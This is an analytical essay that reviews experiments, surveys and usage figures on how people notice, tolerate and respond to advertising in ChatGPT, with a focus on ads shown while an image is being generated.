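Nobody appears to have published measurements of how people respond to ads during image generation. Schwartz described the ad he got in November, but not how other users felt about theirs. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other chatbot ads, research on waiting, and surveys. Several of the surveys predate ads in ChatGPT, so respondents had to imagine them.

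### Noticing an ad in a chatbot

People often overlook ads that a chatbot includes in its replies. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT, inferred users' interests from their messages and mentioned matching products in its answers. The 179 participants got replies with no ads, unlabeled ads, or ads with a disclosure. Among those who got the disclosure, 49% did not notice any ads. Tang reported in *Ads that Talk Back*, a presentation on the same study, that only two participants clicked on the disclosure.

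Participants rated replies with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. Those who got the notice found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. The product mentions worked the same way in both groups, so people seem to have objected to the advertising once they knew about it. Each group had only about 60 people, so the 49% could be off by more than ten points in either direction.

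In Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), Ines Zelch of Friedrich Schiller University Jena described an early user study in which many people did not expect advertising in generated text and often missed it. Adblock Plus, which makes ad-blocking software, has an interest in publicizing such findings, but they agree with those of Tang and colleagues.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a larger experiment that tested whether promotion changes what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive after the study. They marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each participant used either a search engine or one of four versions of a chatbot.

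| How the study promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

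Each participant's score was the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The detection score is the average across all participants.

Putting sponsored books first had a small effect, while having the chatbot argue for them roughly tripled the rate expected by chance. The labels and warning lowered that rate by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the study's margins of error, the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 12 points, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless.

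Salvi and colleagues then offered participants $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions, so people the chatbot had persuaded valued their choice about as much as everyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions, 3 points with the neutral chatbot and 1 point with the search engine.

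The image ads in ChatGPT are most like the neutral chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' study, because ChatGPT does not recommend the advertiser's product while it makes the picture. That suggests a modest effect on what people buy. But the researchers did not test neutral placement with a label, or an ad that stood apart from the results. Their 61% figure is more relevant to Sponsored Agents, though people who chat with one know who is paying for it.

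People probably recognize the image ads more often than the participants in either experiment did. ChatGPT labels the ad, keeps it separate from the answer, and shows it while the user has little else to read. A researcher could test this by asking people afterwards whether they saw an ad and who the advertiser was.

### Before, inside or after the answer

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested where in a reply people prefer to see an ad. They took 258 conversations and placed the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. Participants compared two versions at a time on six questions, including which version they preferred overall and which ad they would be more likely to click. Each conversation had six pairs of positions, and participants judged each pair with and without a "Sponsored" label, for a total of 18,576 judgments (258 × 6 × 2 × 6).

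Ai and colleagues converted the judgments into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so a score of 0.25 means that a position is neither liked nor disliked. These are the scores for overall preference:

| Position of the ad | With a label | Without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.176 | 0.132 |
| Late in the answer | 0.252 | 0.352 |
| After the answer | 0.364 | 0.281 |

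Two scores can also be turned into a prediction about a direct choice. Among people who prefer one labeled version to the other, the share who choose the ad after the answer over the ad before it should be about:

0.364 ÷ (0.364 + 0.176) = 67%

Among labeled ads, those placed after the answer also scored highest on the question about clicking, at 0.369. This supports OpenAI's original decision to put the standard ad below the reply, since users and advertisers would both favor that position.

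The experiment is only weak evidence against showing ads during image generation. Ads placed before the result were the least popular, but an ad above a written answer makes people read past it to reach text that is already there. An ad shown during image generation appears before the picture is ready and disappears when it arrives.

Participants also compared one ad with another and never saw a version without ads. They may have preferred the ad at the end because it was the easiest to ignore. If so, they might prefer no ad to one shown during image generation, but mind that ad less than one that stays on the page.

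### Ads that people have to sit through

The experiment closest to the visual format is in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026). The 228 British participants each made three searches in an imitation of ChatGPT and saw three video ads that they could not skip, each lasting either 6 or 30 seconds. Some saw one ad after each request, which delayed the results. The others saw all three ads either before or after their searches.

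Participants then rated how absorbing, frustrating, attractive, rewarding and worthwhile the search experience was. The researchers combined the answers into an engagement score, where a higher number is better:

| When the ads appeared | 6-second ads | 30-second ads |
|---|---|---|
| Before or after all the searches | 2.85 | 1.94 |
| Between each request and its results | 2.16 | 2.46 |

Rosendo-Rios and Shukla concluded that longer ads work better in the middle of a search because short ones interrupt people without offering anything of substance. The evidence is fairly weak. When ads interrupted a search, the long ones scored only 0.30 points higher. If the four groups were about the same size, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in fifteen. Most of the statistical strength comes from people who saw ads before or after searching, who strongly preferred the short ones.

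The 6-second ads scored 0.69 points lower when they delayed the results than when they didn't. This suggests people resent even a brief ad that keeps them from something they asked for, but the 30-second ads scored higher when they delayed the results. The study had no group without ads, so it can't show how much any of these ads worsened the experience.

Earlier research on video ads is just as mixed. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla's review cites 2015 work by Goodrich and colleagues in which longer ads seemed less intrusive and helped people remember the message, but also a 2018 study by Riedel and colleagues in which longer ads seemed more intrusive and led people to avoid them. A longer ad takes more of the viewer's time but can communicate more, and which effect matters more may depend on whether the ad is funny or dull.

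ChatGPT's image ads differ from all of these because they don't add to the wait. A 30-second commercial before a video delays the viewer by 30 seconds, while someone who sees an ad during a 30-second image request would have waited that long anyway and is free to look elsewhere. If lost time is the main reason people dislike forced ads, they should mind these much less. Users might still blame the ad for the wait, because they can't tell how long the image would have taken without it.

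If Rosendo-Rios and Shukla are right that very short ads irritate people, faster image models could make these ads more annoying as well as less valuable. The effect would probably be smaller than with video, since people can understand a picture of a sofa in a second or two, while a 6-second commercial may end before viewers understand it.

The same paper included an experiment on whether pictures are more intrusive than text. The 208 British participants searched for discounts on clothes and saw a text ad, an image ad or a still from a video ad. The three groups gave almost identical ratings of intrusiveness (4.13, 3.95 and 4.13) and had almost identical engagement scores. This is mildly encouraging for a format built on images. But each group had only about 70 people, so the experiment could have missed a small difference, and a single ad in a made-up search can't show how people feel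 after seeing dozens.

### Filling the wait

Giving people something to look at can make a wait feel shorter. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reviews several studies of this effect. Interactive animations distracted people from the passing time and left them more satisfied than passive animations or ordinary progress bars did. In phone apps, people also preferred loading screens that changed color and responded to touch. Without such distractions, users of web applications became much less satisfied when a response took longer than 12 seconds.

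These results support showing something on the screen while ChatGPT makes a picture. An ad with several images might work, though it is closer to a passive animation because the main way to interact with it is to click and leave. A small game or a gallery of pictures made from similar prompts could fill the time just as well without selling anything. OpenAI would have to compare ads with those alternatives and with a plain progress display to find out whether ads help.

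Another way to improve a wait is to show people the work they are waiting for. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton called this effect the "labor illusion" in a 2011 paper. They built imitation travel and dating websites and showed some users what the site was doing, such as which airlines it was searching. These users valued the service more than users who got identical results immediately did.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, point out that the benefit in those experiments came from the display, not the delay. Buell and Norton tried waits of 10 to 60 seconds. People valued the service more with the display at every wait length, but their ratings tended to fall as the wait grew. Changing how many sites the service actually searched made no difference.

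ChatGPT already shows its work when it displays the unfinished picture and its progress. An ad doesn't add to this effect because it isn't evidence that ChatGPT is working on the picture. It could weaken the effect by drawing people's eyes away from the picture, but OpenAI's mock-up keeps the picture in view alongside the ad, which should limit the distraction.

Chen and colleagues found that people were much more likely to vote for an AI answer when they watched it appear gradually than when the same text appeared all at once. They studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which the visitor watched appear, or showed the stored one all at once. Among 265 texts shown both ways, texts won 57% of their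 decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors also called the instant versions superficial or incorrect more often.

Gradual text may have this effect because it looks like the product of more effort, or simply because it is easier to read. Chen and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. Only the first would apply to a picture, so the effect could be much smaller for images than for text.

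The researchers also measured how waiting affected users. Congestion at AI companies sometimes slowed answers on compar:IA for reasons unrelated to what the visitor had asked. Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of roughly 22%. Most of the drop occurred in the slowest fifth of waits. Slower answers did not receive noticeably more or fewer votes. In a separate set of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, congestion also made people less likely to continue the conversation.

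Delays fared better in a laboratory experiment. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's first word. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than the other two groups did, and the delay did not change how people used the chatbot. But these participants had tasks to complete, while visitors to compar:IA could leave whenever they liked, so the field data are a better guide to whether people will put up with slow image generation.

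An ad could help OpenAI if it makes a 20-second wait feel like 15 seconds and more people stay to request another picture. If OpenAI lengthened the wait to fit the ad in, it would probably lose some of those requests. None of this research compared an ad with an empty wait of the same length.

### What people tell pollsters

Survey results on public opinion vary widely depending on the question. Ipsos surveyed 1,085 American adults online on 27 and 28 January 2026 (EMARKETER, *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing*), about two weeks before ChatGPT's first ads. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* reported that 63% said ads in AI search results would make them trust those results less.

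People may have read "in AI search results" to mean ads inside the answers, which OpenAI has promised not to run. An ad beside an unfinished picture gives users less reason for distrust, since they can see whether the picture matches their request. They may still trust ChatGPT less overall if they come to see it as a place that sells things.

Other surveys from around that time also found resistance. In a January survey of 1,068 American adults by Mod7 Research Strategy, 46% of people who use AI assistants were resistant to both ads and AI agents that shop for them (EMARKETER, *Most genAI users reject AI ads and shopping agents alike*). A pollster wrote in Fortune (2026) that 26% of consumers find AI ads helpful and nearly half believe ads would damage a chatbot's credibility.

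*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an older, much smaller survey with even more negative results. Of 48 people surveyed in April 2025, 31 called ads in AI replies unacceptable and 2 called them acceptable, though over half expected to see such ads within a year. Respondents worried most about hidden influence, but one asked whether unrelated ads would appear, and Juozas Kaziukėnas later saw one for pet food.

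People are more tolerant of ads when a survey question reminds them that ads pay for free use, but the exact wording still matters. Of British adults who had used an AI tool in the past three months, 21% told YouGov they would be open to seeing ads if the tool stayed free. The research company Zappi surveyed 1,000 American users of AI assistants for its report *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, and 60% of those on free plans said they would keep using a free version with ads.

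Those two results are compatible. A person can dislike ads, tell YouGov they are not open to them, and still keep using ChatGPT because it is useful and free. Zappi's question is better for predicting whether people will leave, and YouGov's for predicting whether they will be happy about staying.

Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes a poll of 409 online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada, taken from 6 to 9 February, just before the first ads appeared. Only 6% said they would switch to a paid tier to avoid ads. The figure is rough because Forrester did not weight the answers to match the countries' populations.

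Rosendo-Rios and Shukla came closer to a real decision by asking some of their 306 American participants to choose between a free plan with an older AI model and no ads, a free plan with the latest model and ads, and a $20 subscription without ads. The plan with ads got 70% of the choices, the free plan without ads 18%, and the subscription 12%. More than half of the people who already paid for an AI service also chose the plan with ads, though there were only 33 people in that group.

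That choice was still hypothetical, and the researchers had designed the plan with ads to be attractive. In another experiment, with 302 participants, they added a $10 plan with fewer ads, and only 30% preferred the free plan with ads. They also asked for ratings instead of a choice, so the extra plan may not explain the whole drop.

ChatGPT's free users can turn off ads by accepting fewer messages. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people do this. That figure would be better evidence of how much people dislike the ads than another opinion poll, because each person who switches gives up something useful. It would still leave out users who dislike the ads but need the messages more.

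### What people do

OpenAI's public evidence on user behavior consists mainly of claims about how often people close ads. In March, OpenAI reported that users rarely dismissed ads and trusted ChatGPT as much as before. In June, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, it said the rate at which people closed ads had fallen by 50% since February.

That figure comes from spoken remarks by OpenAI executives, and the company does not seem to have published it. EMARKETER's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions* credits it to Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, citing the trade magazine Adweek. *OpenAI Wants You to Treat ChatGPT as an Ad Channel* (Crozer, 2026), a marketing agency's blog post, calls the measure "cross-out rates" and seems to credit David Dugan, OpenAI's head of global ad solutions. AdExchanger reported firsthand that both executives spoke to a small group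 of reporters in Cannes, and the remark probably came from that event.

A 50% fall in the share of ads that people close is hard to interpret without knowing the starting share. If it fell from 2% to 1%, people were already leaving nearly all ads open before the fall. If it fell from 20% to 10%, one ad in ten still bothers someone enough to close it.

EMARKETER interpreted the decline as a sign that ads had become more relevant. That is possible, since OpenAI had more advertisers to choose from by June. But people may also have stopped bothering to close the ads once the novelty wore off, as they do with banners on other websites. Users who especially disliked the ads may have turned them off or left, which would lower the rate at which the remaining users closed them. OpenAI could check whether this happened by following the same people from their first ad onward, including those who later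 stopped seeing ads.

Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Showcases ChatGPT Ads and Codex at Cannes Lions* reports that Dugan also discussed how often people saw an ad and then left ChatGPT. Leaving is more serious than closing an ad, but people often leave because they have got what they wanted. If 30% of users leave after a reply with an ad, the ad drove some of them away only if fewer would have left after the same reply without it.

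The claim about trust has a similar problem, because OpenAI did not explain how it measured trust or whether it compared people who saw ads with people who didn't. If one user in ten had seen an ad by March and trust among them had fallen by 5 points, the average for all users would have fallen by only half a point, which could easily look like no effect.

Outside data are more worrying for OpenAI because they show people spending less time in ChatGPT, but they don't show that ads caused the decline. Digiday reported estimates from the analytics company Apptopia that the average daily user spent 25.2 minutes in ChatGPT on 2 March and 20.6 minutes on 11 May, a fall of 18.3%. The average was stable in the weeks just after ads began. Ads may have had a delayed effect, since people saw more of them as the test grew, but faster answers, competing chatbots or an influx of casual users could also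 have lowered the average.

Ads are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop because it is so large. If a third of users were seeing ads and everyone had started with the same usage, those who saw ads would have had to cut their time by 55% to lower the average by 18.3%. People who disliked the ads that much would probably have quit or paid for Plus.

Subscriptions have grown, but many subscribers wanted better models or higher limits. OpenAI has not reported how many upgraded after seeing ads, so the 6% in Forrester's poll can't be checked against what people did. It would be useful to compare the share of free users who upgraded in countries with ads and in similar countries that did not yet have them.

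The dismissal rate for the visual format would be a poor measure of how people respond, even if OpenAI published it. The ad disappears by itself when the picture is ready, so an annoyed user has little reason to close it. A low rate could mean that people like the ad, ignore it or have put down their phones.

A better measure would be whether people ask for another picture. If OpenAI withheld these ads from a random half of users to test whether the ads cause purchases, it could count second requests in the same experiment. If 22% of people usually asked for a second picture and ads lowered that by 1.3 percentage points, as a doubled wait did for second questions on compar:IA, OpenAI would need about 16,000 people in each half for a good chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could find that many people among its users, though an outside laboratory would struggle to recruit them.
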